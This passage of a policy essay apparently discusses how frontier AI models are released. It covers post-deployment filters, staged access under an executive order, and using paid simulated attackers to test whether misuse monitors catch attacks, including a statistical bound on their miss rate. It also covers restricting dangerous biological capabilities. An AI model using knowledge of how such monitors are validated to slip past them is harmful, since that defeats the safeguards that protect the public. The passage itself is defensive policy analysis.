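Rapid response is of little use if the first clear sign of trouble is an outbreak. Even when a warning comes in time, the repairs may be superficial. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to fix a live system too quickly to retrain the whole model, so they may have to add a filter while the dangerous ability remains. Supporters of monitoring can reply that no review before release can test a use that nobody has invented yet, and that CNAS's reserve plan would let the government tighten the rules as evidence accumulates. That reply is strong for most cyber risks and ordinary product failures but weak for biology, because the evidence that voluntary testing had failed might be a catastrophe.

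Executive Order 14409 offers staged release as a compromise. The government gets a model first, then trusted partners, then everyone else. A small first stage limits the number of dangerous cases while the developer finds out how well its monitoring works. The main weakness is that trusted partners don't behave like attackers, so if 200 banks and power companies use a model for two months without misusing it, the developer has learned very little about how attackers will use it.

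In cyber, defenders of staged release argue convincingly that the partners can use those two months to repair their own systems, whether or not the developer learns anything about attackers. To learn about attackers, the developer could pay people to pose as them and widen access only when its monitors catch enough of the simulated attacks. If the monitors caught all of 29 independent attacks, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that they would miss fewer than about 10% of similar ones. Members of both parties support bills that would make risk frameworks compulsory for frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such frameworks would be a sensible place to set the conditions for widening access.

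For the most dangerous biological capabilities, where a head start helps defenders much less, the developer should stage the release by type of user, starting with identified scientists at institutions that can supervise their work. If the safeguards never become reliable enough for anonymous users, it should keep those capabilities restricted.
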